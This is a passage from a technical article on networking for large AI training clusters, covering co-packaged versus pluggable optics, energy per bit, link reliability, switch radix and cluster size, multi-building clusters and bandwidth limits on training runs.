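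The remaining option is to send more data on each wavelength, by using faster symbols or more levels of brightness. Optical engineers are trying to go from about 100 billion to 200 billion symbols per second, and they face the same trade-off between speed and noise as in copper.

A link with many slow channels saves energy because it can use two brightness levels and do without a DSP. Kohli and Teissier, who favour VCSELs, estimate about 0.75 pJ/bit for an array running at 32 Gb/s per laser. They assume several improvements not yet combined in one device, and the best VCSEL engine they cite used 0.9 pJ/bit at 108 Gb/s, not counting the rest of the link. Microsoft's microscopic LEDs use 3.6 pJ/bit, but the plastic fibre bundles that carry their light lose about half of it every five metres.

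NVIDIA has built prototypes along the same lines. According to *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer*, from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, they send eight wavelengths through one fibre, each carrying 32 Gb/s. The optical engines sit on the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the chips within a package, so the electrical path is shorter still. The work is still at the research stage.

### Where the electrical path ends

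Moving the optics closer to the chip shortens the copper path and so reduces the work of the SerDes. Engineers distinguish four arrangements. The energy figures are Kohli and Teissier's totals for the whole link, including the SerDes.

| Arrangement | Where the copper path ends | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module with DSP | front panel, 15 to 30 cm from the chip | 13.5 pJ/bit |
| Linear pluggable module | front panel, with no DSP there | 10 pJ/bit |
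| Near-package optics | detachable engine on its own base beside the chip's package | not given |
| Co-packaged optics | engine inside the package, a few centimetres away or less | about 8 pJ/bit |

For comparison, they give 5 pJ/bit for a metre of passive copper cable.

The DSP uses about half of an ordinary module's power, which explains the interest in linear modules, which omit it. Without the DSP, the SerDes in the switch has to correct the signal over the whole path, so the SerDes's energy rises from 3.5 to 5 pJ/bit while the module's falls from 10 to 5. Linear modules have so far sold poorly. Co-packaging removes most of the copper path, so the link needs neither the DSP nor a powerful SerDes. Near-package optics keeps a somewhat longer copper path so that technicians can detach the optical engine.

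Meta's measurements, presented at the optical communications conference ECOC in 2025, suggest that co-packaging saves more energy than the table implies. Meta found that a pluggable module used about 15 watts per 800 Gb/s, while the optical engines and lasers in Broadcom's Bailly switch used 5.4 watts, or about 65% less. Each bit passes through the sending half of one module and the receiving half of another, so the energy per bit is one module's power divided by its bandwidth in one direction. That is 19 pJ/bit for the pluggable module and 6.75 pJ/bit for the co-packaged engine. Kohli and Teissier's figure for the engine alone, 6.7 pJ/bit, matches Meta's, but their 10 pJ/bit for a pluggable module is only about half of what Meta measured.

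Co-packaging has not yet made links denser. Patel and colleagues say that the optical engines in NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switch carry no more data per millimetre of chip edge than a SerDes driving pluggable modules, partly because NVIDIA still uses a SerDes between the chip and the engine. Wide, slow connections such as UCIe would carry several times as much per millimetre, and the number of fibres and wavelengths would then limit the density.

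### What Meta's reliability test found

Meta ran 15 Bailly switches, each with 51.2 Tb/s of capacity, in a laboratory at high temperature. Broadcom (2025) announced that the links had run for a million 400 Gb/s port-hours without a link flap. Patel and colleagues add that the error-correcting code never failed in this period. Only one block contained more than ten errors, and the code can repair up to 15 per block.

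Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours, equivalent to running 15 switches with 128 such ports each for about 325 days. The first uncorrectable errors appeared only after four million port-hours. The co-packaged links averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with about 550,000 for pluggable modules.

One limitation of the results is that Broadcom, which makes the switch, took part in the study. According to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*, the pluggable modules failed far more often under laboratory stress, so the gap may be smaller in normal use. Dust and changing temperatures in a working data centre could also cause faults that do not occur in a laboratory.

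Drew Alduino, who directs optical infrastructure at Meta, told a summit covered by Converge Digest that interruptions matter more than broken parts, because firmware faults and brief resets also disrupt training. Patel and colleagues report that a cluster with nearly a million pluggable links can suffer dozens of interruptions a day, and that suppliers find no fault in 80% of returned modules. Many interruptions therefore seem to come from dirt, poor contacts and variation between ports. A factory-assembled optical engine should reduce these problems.

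By March 2026 Meta had collected over 50 million device-hours on newer co-packaged systems, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). Early results still favoured co-packaging, but Alduino wanted longer tests before relying on a failure rate.

Customers have begun to report results. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs with NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* reports up to five times the power efficiency, up to 15 times the reliability, and a median temperature of 36 °C for the optical parts, compared with 51 °C for pluggable modules. NVIDIA backs Lambda, and these are best-case figures for a scale-out network, where software can often send traffic around a broken link.

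### Joining 72 GPUs with light

NVIDIA kept optics out of the NVL72 because they would have used too much power. Each GPU sends 7.2 Tb/s, which would take nine 800 Gb/s modules at the GPU and nine more at the switch. The rack's 72 GPUs would therefore need 1,296 modules. At 16 watts each, these would use 20.7 kW, about a sixth of the rack's 120 kW power budget.

The energy per bit gives the same result. The 72 GPUs send 518 Tb/s and receive as much, for a total of 1,037 Tb/s. Sixteen watts per 800 Gb/s is 20 pJ/bit, which at 1,037 Tb/s comes to 20.7 kW.

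| Optical parts | Energy per bit | Power for 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 W pluggable modules at both ends | 20 pJ | 20.7 kW |
| Co-packaged engines as Meta measured them | 6.75 pJ | 7.0 kW |
| Optics at 5 pJ/bit | 5 pJ | 5.2 kW |

At 5 pJ/bit, an optical link uses a quarter of the power of today's modules. Current products are already close to this, since Patel and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's co-packaged scale-out switch uses 4 to 5 watts per 800 Gb/s, or 5 to 6 pJ/bit. These figures leave out the SerDes. Based on Kohli and Teissier's totals, all the links in a co-packaged rack would use about 8.3 kW, compared with about 5.2 kW in a copper rack. Optical links therefore still use more power than copper over distances that copper can cover, but the difference has shrunk to a few per cent of the rack's power.

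Cost and space were also arguments against modules. Patel and colleagues assume a price of $1,000 for a generic 1.6 Tb/s module, so the 648 modules needed for one rack would cost about $650,000. Each of the nine switch trays would need 36 modules, but only 32 fit on the front of a switch one rack unit high, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026).

More connections also mean more frequent faults. The 1,037 Tb/s is equivalent to 2,592 port ends at 400 Gb/s each. If Meta's failure rates applied, a rack joined by pluggable modules would have a failure about every nine days, and one with co-packaged engines about every six weeks. Operators would have to plan for failures in both cases, because a single failed link in a tightly joined group can hold up all its chips.

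Energy per bit has to fall fast enough to keep up with growing bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that NVIDIA's roadmap raises the bandwidth of a rack, counting both directions, from about 130 TB/s for Blackwell to more than 1 PB/s for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Carrying 1 PB/s (8,000 Tb/s) would take 160 kW with today's pluggable modules and 40 kW at 5 pJ/bit.

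### Google's pods and Huawei's CloudMatrix

Google has used optical links to build much larger domains than NVIDIA's, and its Ironwood pods join up to 9,216 TPUs. The basic unit is a cube of 64 chips, four along each side. Each chip connects to six neighbours, using copper for links inside the cube and fibre for links that leave it. A cube has 384 link ends, of which 96 are on its outer faces, so a quarter of the connections are optical. That is 1.5 optical modules per chip, while a switched optical rack with Blackwell's bandwidth would need 18 per GPU.

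Google gives up some bandwidth and much flexibility in return. It lists Ironwood's links at 1.2 TB/s per chip, counting both directions. That is 4.8 Tb/s each way, two-thirds of Blackwell's bandwidth. A chip reaches this rate only when it exchanges data with all six neighbours at once, since each link carries 0.8 Tb/s each way. In a grid of 16 by 24 by 24 chips whose edges wrap around, a message to a random chip takes 16 hops on average and at most 32.

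The drawback is clearest when every chip has to send data to distant ones. The 768 links between two equal halves of that grid carry 614 Tb/s each way, or 0.13 Tb/s for each of the 4,608 chips on one side. That is less than a fifth of the bandwidth of a scale-out port, whereas each GPU in an NVL72 keeps its full 7.2 Tb/s. Developers can avoid most of this loss when each group of chips exchanges data along one line of the grid, which suits tensor and data parallelism well. Expert parallelism fits a grid less well because every chip may need to send data to every other.

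Fibre also lets Google change how the cubes are connected. Its optical circuit switches use mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier pod, TPUv4, as evidence that such reconfigurable links keep the working chips in use when others fail.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 instead connects each of its 384 accelerators to every other through switches. When the system came out in 2025, SemiAnalysis put its bandwidth at 2.8 Tb/s per chip each way, about two-fifths of Blackwell's. With optical modules at both ends of each link, that takes 5,376 modules of 400 Gb/s, which would use about 43 kW at 20 pJ/bit. Huawei spent heavily on optics to connect many chips that are individually weaker than NVIDIA's. Its coming Ascend 960 uses near-package optics, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026), and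 Kohli and Teissier say the company plans a domain of more than 9,000 chips.

Pluggable optics can already join hundreds or thousands of accelerators, but nobody has yet sold domains of that size in volume with NVLink's bandwidth between every pair of chips.

### NVIDIA's NVL576 and NVL1152

NVIDIA plans to use copper links within racks and optical links between them. In the eight-rack NVL576, copper would connect the GPUs to the switches in their own rack, and co-packaged optics would connect those switches to a second layer of switches. If the second layer had full bandwidth and each GPU sent 14.4 Tb/s, as in Rubin, the optical links would carry about 16,600 Tb/s, counting both directions. At 5 pJ/bit, they would use 83 kW, or about 10 kW per rack. Today's pluggable modules would use more than 40 kW per rack.

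When SemiAnalysis reported Kyber's delay, it also said that the NVL576 would probably slip or ship only in small numbers. The firm did not expect a production-ready NVLink switch with co-packaged optics until Feynman, and thought AMD's MI500X and Google's TPUv8i could overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the largest domain for Rubin Ultra in 2027 might then be no bigger than the one on sale now.

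The NVL1152 is further away, as it belongs to the Feynman generation, which is due in 2028. Its 1,152 packages equal eight Kyber racks of 144, so it depends on the midplane as well as the optics.

Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that the company's roadmap for co-packaged optics had not changed, 虎嗅网 reported. Her statement does not contradict SemiAnalysis's account of Feynman. The co-packaged products that have reached customers are scale-out switches, and NVIDIA's Ethernet version has been in mass production since August, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *AI運算再快也怕「塞車」 解析破局關鍵CPO共同封裝光學*. Patel and colleagues describe these switches as practice for the larger scale-up market.

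Other companies may use optical links within the rack at about the same time. Celestial AI, which makes optical links, expects sales to reach a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2028, and Patel and colleagues believe most of those sales will come from Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerator. Alduino expects that domains of more than 256 accelerators will probably need optics.

### A common optical layer

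In March 2026 AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI formed a group to specify optical links for scale-up domains. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect* describes the plan. The Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) agreement starts with four wavelengths of 50 Gb/s each, or 200 Gb/s in each direction, then rises to 800 Gb/s per fibre and eventually to 3.2 Tb/s or more. It takes the slower, wider approach that saves energy, with only two levels of brightness per wavelength.

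OCI covers pluggable, on-board and co-packaged optics. It specifies the optical signal but not the protocol chips use to exchange messages, so it could carry either NVLink or UALink, an open alternative that AMD and others have promoted. In December 2026 Marvell stopped developing dedicated UALink switches because its main customers had chosen Ethernet for scale-up networks (Tom's Hardware, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, 2026). OCI is not tied to a protocol, so the same optical parts could still serve the Ethernet systems. The agreement alone does not put any product on sale, and its members compete with one another.

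### Cost, lasers and repair

Co-packaged optics should be cheaper to make than pluggable modules, but buyers may not save money. For a 115 Tb/s switch, Patel and colleagues estimate $72,000 for pluggable modules and $35,000 to $40,000 for optical engines and lasers. With a 60% gross margin for the switch maker, the customer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the co-packaged parts. Customers can also choose among a dozen competing module suppliers, while a co-packaged switch ties them to its maker. Common specifications such as OCI would restore some of that competition. Inside a rack, co-packaged optics competes with passive copper, which Alduino calls the "gold standard" for cost and maturity.

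Lasers are among the parts most likely to fail, and they age faster when hot. Designers therefore put them in a separate removable unit and bring the light to the package by fibre. Each connection loses some light, so the lasers must be more powerful. In one design that Patel and colleagues describe, each laser must emit about 280 milliwatts. However, Lambda's switches need a quarter as many lasers as pluggable modules would, and technicians can replace a failed source without touching the rest.

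Repairing the optical engine is harder. A technician can swap a pluggable module in seconds, but a broken engine may force the operator to take out the entire switch. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06% for failures that technicians could not repair on site, each of which would disable 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Alduino said that Meta had seen no such failure in 15 million device-hours, so the 0.06% is presumably an upper limit. Alduino considers the technology feasible but says "the real question now is 'should we'" deploy it.

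Engineers can reduce the damage with spare capacity. Microsoft added extra channels and simple error correction to its microLED links, and Kohli and Teissier say this nearly eliminates interruptions. Software can also work around broken links. In *OMRC*, Ding, Pradeep and Singh (2026) studied optical networks that connect accelerators directly and have several parallel copies, called planes. An existing protocol sends traffic around a failed link through other accelerators, which uses up their bandwidth. The method in *OMRC* instead moves the whole exchange onto intact planes. In simulations with several failures, it achieved up to 4.74 times the existing protocol's bandwidth.

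### Supply of lasers and packaging

Even if customers want optical domains, factories cannot yet make enough parts. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X package needs 36 optical engines on one base. If each engine had a 99% chance of being attached successfully, about 70% of the packages would have no fault. In June, Liu (2026) reported in *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* that inconsistent yields had raised fears of further delay. In July, the analyst firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, named engine yields, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging as possible constraints. Laser supply is also a problem because most lasers use indium phosphide wafers, which come mainly from China, the United States and Japan.

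To ease these bottlenecks, NVIDIA invested $2 billion each in Marvell and the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent. In October 2026 it also signed an agreement with the packaging company SPIL to expand capacity for optical engines fifteenfold by mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

A rough estimate suggests that the planned capacity is enough for scale-out networks but not for replacing all copper links with optical ones. Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to ship 10,000 to 15,000 co-packaged switches in 2026. Fifteen times that number, at 115 Tb/s each, would provide 17 to 26 million Tb/s of optical bandwidth a year. Fubon Research forecasts that NVIDIA will supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028. Giving each of them 14.4 Tb/s of optical NVLink, with engines at both ends, would take about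 357 million Tb/s, so the planned capacity would cover only 5 to 7% of the need. Keeping copper inside each rack would not reduce the need much if the second layer of switches had full bandwidth. The first optical NVLink domains will therefore probably be scarce or have less bandwidth between racks.

### Better pluggable modules

Pluggable modules keep improving while co-packaging matures. Andy Bechtolsheim, a founder of the switch maker Arista, was still arguing for linear modules in 2025, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). He also co-wrote the article in Optics & Photonics News, which promotes XPO, a liquid-cooled module that fits up to four times as much bandwidth into a switch's front panel as current modules. According to the article, co-packaging moves optical assembly and testing into the switch factory, where faults cost more to fix, and makes customers choose the type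 of optics earlier.

NVIDIA is backing both approaches. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Cisco announced a module for 400 Gb/s electrical lanes, with a total bandwidth of up to 12.8 Tb/s. The companies promise four times the bandwidth density and 1.3 times the power efficiency of modules with 200 Gb/s lanes.

These modules weaken the case for co-packaging in scale-out networks, where front-panel space is tight and easy repair matters a lot. They help much less in the scale-up domain. A 1.3-fold efficiency gain would cut the 20.7 kW for 72 Blackwell GPUs to about 16 kW, which is still more than twice what Meta's co-packaged engines would use. Rubin's doubled bandwidth would then raise the total to 32 kW.

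## What limits the size of the whole cluster

The number of racks an operator can connect depends on how many ports the switches have and how many layers of switches the operator will pay for. Copper's short reach doesn't limit it, because most links between racks already run over fibre. Large clusters also have to keep training while links fail, and the largest no longer fit in a single building.

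### How many GPUs a layered network can join

The number of ports on a switch is its radix, written *k*. In the usual design, a first-layer switch connects half of its ports to GPUs' network cards and the other half to second-layer switches, so all its GPUs can send data out at full speed at once. Each second-layer switch connects to *k* first-layer switches, which serve *k*/2 GPUs each, so two layers join *k*²/2 GPUs.

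With a third layer, the second-layer switches must also use half of their ports for upward links. The lower two layers then form pods of (*k*/2)² GPUs, and each third-layer switch can connect to *k* pods, for a total of *k* × (*k*/2)² GPUs. Each further layer multiplies the total by *k*/2, so the maximum for *L* layers is 2(*k*/2)^*L*, the formula that Patel and colleagues give.

| Ports per switch | Layers | Maximum number of GPUs |
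|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 128 | 3 | 524,288 |
| 512 | 2 | 131,072 |

Three layers of 128-port switches are therefore enough to connect half a million GPUs. By the same formula, three layers of 512-port switches could connect over 33 million. Khashab and colleagues put the limit of such a network at 16 million, but both numbers are far larger than any cluster that companies plan.

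### Splitting ports to save a layer

Operators can raise a switch's radix, the number of ports it has, without buying a bigger switch by combining fewer of the chip's lanes into each port. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft did this in their largest training clusters. A 51.2 Tb/s switch has 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, so even three layers of switches can connect at most 65,536 GPUs. The same switch has 512 ports at 100 Gb/s. The companies therefore split each 800 Gb/s network card into eight 100 Gb/s ports and built eight separate networks, called planes, each of which reaches every GPU. Two layers can then connect 131,072 GPUs, and each GPU still has 800 Gb/s in total.

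Some newer switches split the connections internally, so the operator doesn't have to divide the cables. NVIDIA's SN6800, for example, combines four switch chips and has 512 ports of 800 Gb/s. A fibre shuffle inside the box spreads the connections across the chips.

Faster lanes affect bandwidth per GPU more than cluster size. A switch chip with 512 lanes moves 51.2 Tb/s at 100 Gb/s per lane and 102.4 Tb/s at 200 Gb/s. Doubling the lane rate doubles the number of 800 Gb/s ports from 64 to 128, which quadruples the size of a two-layer network if the ports aren't split. But the chip can have at most 512 ports, one per lane, at either speed. If lane rates stopped rising, operators could still connect as many GPUs as before, but bandwidth per GPU would grow more slowly.

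Removing a layer also reduces the equipment needed. A network for *N* GPUs built from *k*-port switches needs 2*N*/*k* switches in every layer except the top, which needs *N*/*k*, and each layer adds *N* links. For 65,536 GPUs, three layers of 64-port switches need 5,120 switches. Eight planes with two layers each use 3,072 of the same switches and two-thirds as much optical capacity.

Each extra layer of switches adds little delay. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds for a tiny message between GPUs under the same first-layer switch, and 6.54 microseconds when it had to pass through the second layer. The longer route has two more switches. A third layer would add another two, and probably another 1.5 microseconds. A transfer of 10 megabytes takes about 100 microseconds at 800 Gb/s, so each layer would lengthen it by 1 or 2%.

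Queues at busy switches can delay messages more than the extra layers do. On a network at 75% load, Khashab and colleagues found that the slowest 1% of messages took about 13 microseconds or more over standard Ethernet, and up to 22 between some pairs of GPUs. Their own method, which chooses a route separately for every packet, reduced this to 8 to 9 microseconds.

### What the network costs

Full bandwidth between all GPUs used to be too expensive for large clusters. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, said that nobody built it because it would have taken four layers of switches. Operators built islands with full bandwidth inside and much less between them. In one Meta design for 32,000 GPUs, the links between islands had a seventh of the bandwidth within each island. The software had to keep tensor and pipeline parallelism inside an island and use only data parallelism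 between islands. Port splitting has since made full bandwidth practical for more than 100,000 GPUs.

Patel and colleagues estimate that the network accounts for 15% of the total cost of a cluster of GB300 racks with three layers of switches. A fourth layer raises this to 18%. Optical transceivers make up 60% of the network's cost if the operator buys NVIDIA's own.

Copper's reach does affect this bill. When the first-layer switch sits in the same rack as the GPUs, copper cables can replace the optical links between them. In Patel and Nishball's design for about 100,000 H100s, this saves 98,304 transceivers and makes a quarter to a third of the GPU network copper. A switch of that generation used about 750 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 with optical modules. Faster lanes will shorten the reach of these cables too, and operators who can no longer use them will have to pay for optics.

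The network takes an even smaller share of the power, about 9% in the same GB300 estimate. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would use 435 MW, including 17 MW (about 4%) for the transceivers. Replacing them with co-packaged optics saves about 2% of the cluster's power with three layers of switches, and 4% if the higher radix also lets the operator remove a layer.

These figures leave out NVLink, whose power is counted with the racks. Finn's 58 watts per GPU, doubled to include the SerDes at the switch, is roughly 5% of the cluster's power, which brings the total for all the links to about 14%.

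### Whether the network will dominate the power bill

Meta once expected networking to take a far larger share of a cluster's power. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Discusses AI Hardware and Co-packaged Optics* covers a talk by Alexis Black Bjorlin, then a Meta vice-president, given when a large training cluster used about 6 MW. Bjorlin showed networking rising to more than 70% of cluster power as the bandwidth of each node grew from 200 to 1,200 GB/s.

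Bandwidth has since come close to that level, but the network's share of power has not. Counting eight accelerators as a node, as in most servers of that period, a node of GB300 GPUs has 800 GB/s of network bandwidth, and a node of Rubin GPUs will have 1,600 GB/s from its scale-out network cards. If energy per bit did not improve at all, and the power of everything else in the cluster grew in line with the GPU's power limit, from 1,400 to 2,300 watts, the network's share would rise from 9% to only about 11%.

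Meta's projection was partly a warning about technology that the industry has since improved. Bjorlin argued that traditional optical modules and Ethernet networks would be inadequate, especially for recommendation models, which look up data in very large tables. Accelerators also use much more power now, since a GB300 uses twice the 700 watts of an H100. The heaviest traffic now stays on copper inside the rack. Even if pluggable modules carried all of that traffic too, at the 20.7 kW per rack calculated earlier, the network would use about a fifth of the cluster's power.

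### How often something breaks

Failures are a more serious constraint on size, because one broken link can stop a whole training run. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a link failure about every 26 minutes. With a million links, the average time between failures is less than three minutes.

Some operators use transceivers that each serve two GPUs, which halves the number of transceivers. Patel and Nishball also calculated the effect of this on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Even if these transceivers last only four years, the interval between failures rises to 42 minutes.

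Link flaps are much more common than permanent failures. Khashab and colleagues used a worst case of ten flaps a minute for a network with about 64,000 endpoints. At that rate, each link would flap on average once every four to nine days, depending on whether the count includes the links to the GPUs. They based the rate on real clusters, which reached it only a small fraction of the time. New networks are the least reliable, because dust from the building site gets into the optical connectors and some cables arrive faulty.

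*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, and one per 54,000 after later improvements. At those rates, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 to 32 minutes. This is close to the 26 minutes estimated for network links alone, although Meta's figure covers faults of every kind.

Other counts of Meta's interruptions don't match this one. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026) says that Meta cut interruptions from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs to about 11. One interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours would be about four a day for 8,000 GPUs, so the two figures probably count different events.

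Despite the interruptions, more than 85% of Meta's pre-training time went into useful work. An average interruption therefore wasted at most 15% of the 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, or about 7,000. That is equivalent to roughly four minutes of a job on 100,000 GPUs. At the same fault rate, a job on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. If each stop still took four minutes, the job would make no progress. Operators who want one synchronised job of that size have to reduce the number of faults that stop it, shorten each stop, or limit each fault's effect to part of the cluster.

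### Surviving the failures

The simplest way to recover from a failure is to reload a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If the software saves one every 100 steps and a step takes two seconds, a failure just before the next save wastes up to 229 GPU-days on a 100,000-GPU cluster. Patel and Nishball describe a faster method, in which a spare GPU copies the model's state from the memory of a working one. Copying 80 GB at 400 Gb/s takes 1.6 seconds, so the failure wastes about four GPU-days.

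This requires spare GPUs. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each NVLink domain as spares. When a larger fault hits a copy of the model, Meta can also isolate that copy and restart it on other hardware. The spares are expensive because, according to ServerNews, more than 11% of the cluster's GPUs are idle or broken at any time. That is more than the few per cent of power or cost that better optics would save.

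The network can also hide many faults from the training software. With eight planes, a GPU that loses one of its links to the first-layer switches keeps seven-eighths of its bandwidth. MRC, a protocol developed by Araujo and colleagues, spreads each transfer's packets over all planes and typically more than 100 paths. When a packet is lost, the network card stops using that path, resends the packet on another and tests the failed path in the background. This takes a few tens of microseconds.

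This has worked well in OpenAI's production runs. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot second-layer switches four times. In the case that Araujo and colleagues plot, training slowed briefly when the switch failed but not during the reboot. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver at a first-layer switch made four links flap repeatedly. The job lost about a quarter of its speed for a minute, then recovered fully. Operators now treat most broken links between switches as low-priority repairs.

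The network cards must switch planes quickly for this to work. Khashab and colleagues simulated 256,000 GPUs on four planes, with links to the GPUs that often dropped and came back. The slowest exchanges took 20% longer if the cards switched to the remaining planes within 10 milliseconds, 53% longer at 100 milliseconds and 260% longer at 300 milliseconds. In tests, NVIDIA's network cards recovered in under 3 milliseconds, while a software method took more than a second.

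Some faults still stop the job. Araujo and colleagues note that all of a card's planes may pass through one optical transceiver, so if that transceiver flaps, the GPU loses every path at once. Such events are rare in their clusters.

### Clusters in several buildings

Large clusters spread across buildings because one building often cannot supply enough power. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes 83,000 GPUs that use 150 MW across five buildings of 30 MW each. Converge Digest reports that, for an earlier cluster of 129,000 H100s, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres, dug new fibre trenches between them and quadrupled the network's capacity.

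Optical transceivers cost more the farther they reach. According to Patel and Nishball, in 2024 transceivers that reach 500 metres to two kilometres could cost 2.5 times as much as those limited to 50 metres, and transceivers for longer distances cost more than ten times as much. Operators therefore usually provide less bandwidth between buildings than within them.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) explains how the company connects the buildings of Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Each building has its own network, and a layer of large switches joins these networks. The bandwidth into this layer is typically about 4.5 times smaller than the bandwidth inside a building. If every GPU with an 800 Gb/s network connection sent data to other buildings at once, each would get about 180 Gb/s.

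Meta puts the bandwidth between two regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second. If 100,000 GPUs shared it, each would have 160 to 480 Gb/s. This is a substantial fraction of the bandwidth each GPU has inside its building, so at these distances bandwidth depends mainly on how much fibre and equipment the operator buys.

Spending more cannot reduce the delay, which grows with the length of the fibre. Some of the buildings that Meta connects are more than 100 km apart, according to Hardwareluxx. A signal takes half a millisecond to travel 100 km, about 75 times the delay that Araujo and colleagues measured across their two-layer network. A round trip of one millisecond would use up most or all of the one to two milliseconds that Xu and colleagues assumed for an exchange in tensor parallelism. Meta therefore keeps urgent traffic within the local networks.

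Long links also need switches with more memory. After a congested switch signals the sender to pause, data keep arriving for one round trip, and the switch has to store them. At 800 Gb/s and a round trip of one millisecond, that is 100 megabytes for every port. Meta uses switches with large buffers for the links between regions and ordinary switches inside the buildings.

Data parallelism tolerates these conditions best. Patel and Nishball describe a way to combine gradients across several islands in three steps. First, the GPUs in each island add up their gradients, leaving each GPU with the island's total for one slice of the model. Next, GPUs that hold the same slice in different islands add their totals together. Finally, the GPUs in each island share the finished slices. Only the second step uses the slow links between islands, and each GPU sends only its own slice over them. Methods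 that communicate less often can reduce this traffic further.

Google trained models across several TPU pods in 2024, using the general data-centre network between them. Network companies now sell equipment specifically for joining distant sites, under the name scale-across. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies developing this equipment.

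### The largest clusters today

The research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power of large data centres from satellite images, permits and public documents. It measures them by the number of H100 GPUs that would provide the same power. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each, so the sites contain fewer chips than these numbers suggest. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists the five largest:

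| Site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| SpaceX Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.1 million |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta area | 769,000 |
| Google, Pryor, Oklahoma | 637,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | 584,000 |

*Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) dates the figure for Colossus 2 to early November 2026. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI business was also adding 660,000 GPUs this year, which would bring its total close to 1.44 million.

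A cluster can be smaller than the site that houses it, because an operator may divide the chips among separate networks or use many of them to run finished models. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, has switched on part of a 1 GW data centre, but *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes the company as running several clusters of 10,000 chips.

Meta and OpenAI have published more about how they wire their clusters:

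| Cluster | Scale | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | hundreds of thousands of GPUs | NVLink domains of 72 GPUs; one network per building; a further layer of switches between buildings |
| OpenAI's cluster with four planes | training jobs of at least 50,000 GPUs | NVLink domains of 72 GPUs; two layers of switches; 4 × 200 Gb/s per network card |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's cluster with eight planes | network tests on 42,000 GPUs | NVLink domains of 72 GPUs; two layers of switches; 8 × 100 Gb/s per network card |

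All three use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and none needs a copper domain larger than the 72-GPU domains now on sale. In February 2026, Meta said the Prometheus network connected tens of thousands of GPUs. By October, according to Lee and colleagues, the cluster had hundreds of thousands and was growing toward about a million, "all functioning in lockstep". A million GPUs is more than ten times the number in the largest job that Araujo and colleagues describe, so Meta will need far fewer interruptions per GPU, or much faster recovery, to use them all for one run.

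## How much bandwidth a training run needs

Operators can connect a million GPUs, but a training run benefits from them only while each GPU spends most of its time calculating. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated how large a run can get before its GPUs spend too much time waiting for data. They measured size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For three-month runs on H100 clusters, they found that efficiency starts to fall at roughly 10²⁸ FLOP (a 1 followed by 28 zeros). They call this point the utilisation cliff, and limited bandwidth is its main cause. Beyond about 10³¹ FLOP, signal delay alone makes it impossible to finish a run in three months, however many GPUs it uses. They call this limit the latency wall. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

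### Why more chips means more data per calculation

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore simplify the model to a stack of blocks with two matrix multiplications each. Each multiplication combines a matrix of parameters with a matrix of activations, which has one column for each token in the batch. They count arithmetic in multiply-accumulates (MACs), each equal to 2 FLOP, and data in 16-bit words.

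The work in one matrix multiplication can be pictured as a cube. Two of its sides are the dimensions of the parameter matrix, and the third is the number of tokens. The cube's volume represents the arithmetic, and the area of its faces represents the data that chips have to exchange. Dividing the cube equally among eight chips halves every side, so each chip gets an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the face area. Each chip therefore moves twice as much data per calculation and needs twice the bandwidth to keep computing at full speed.

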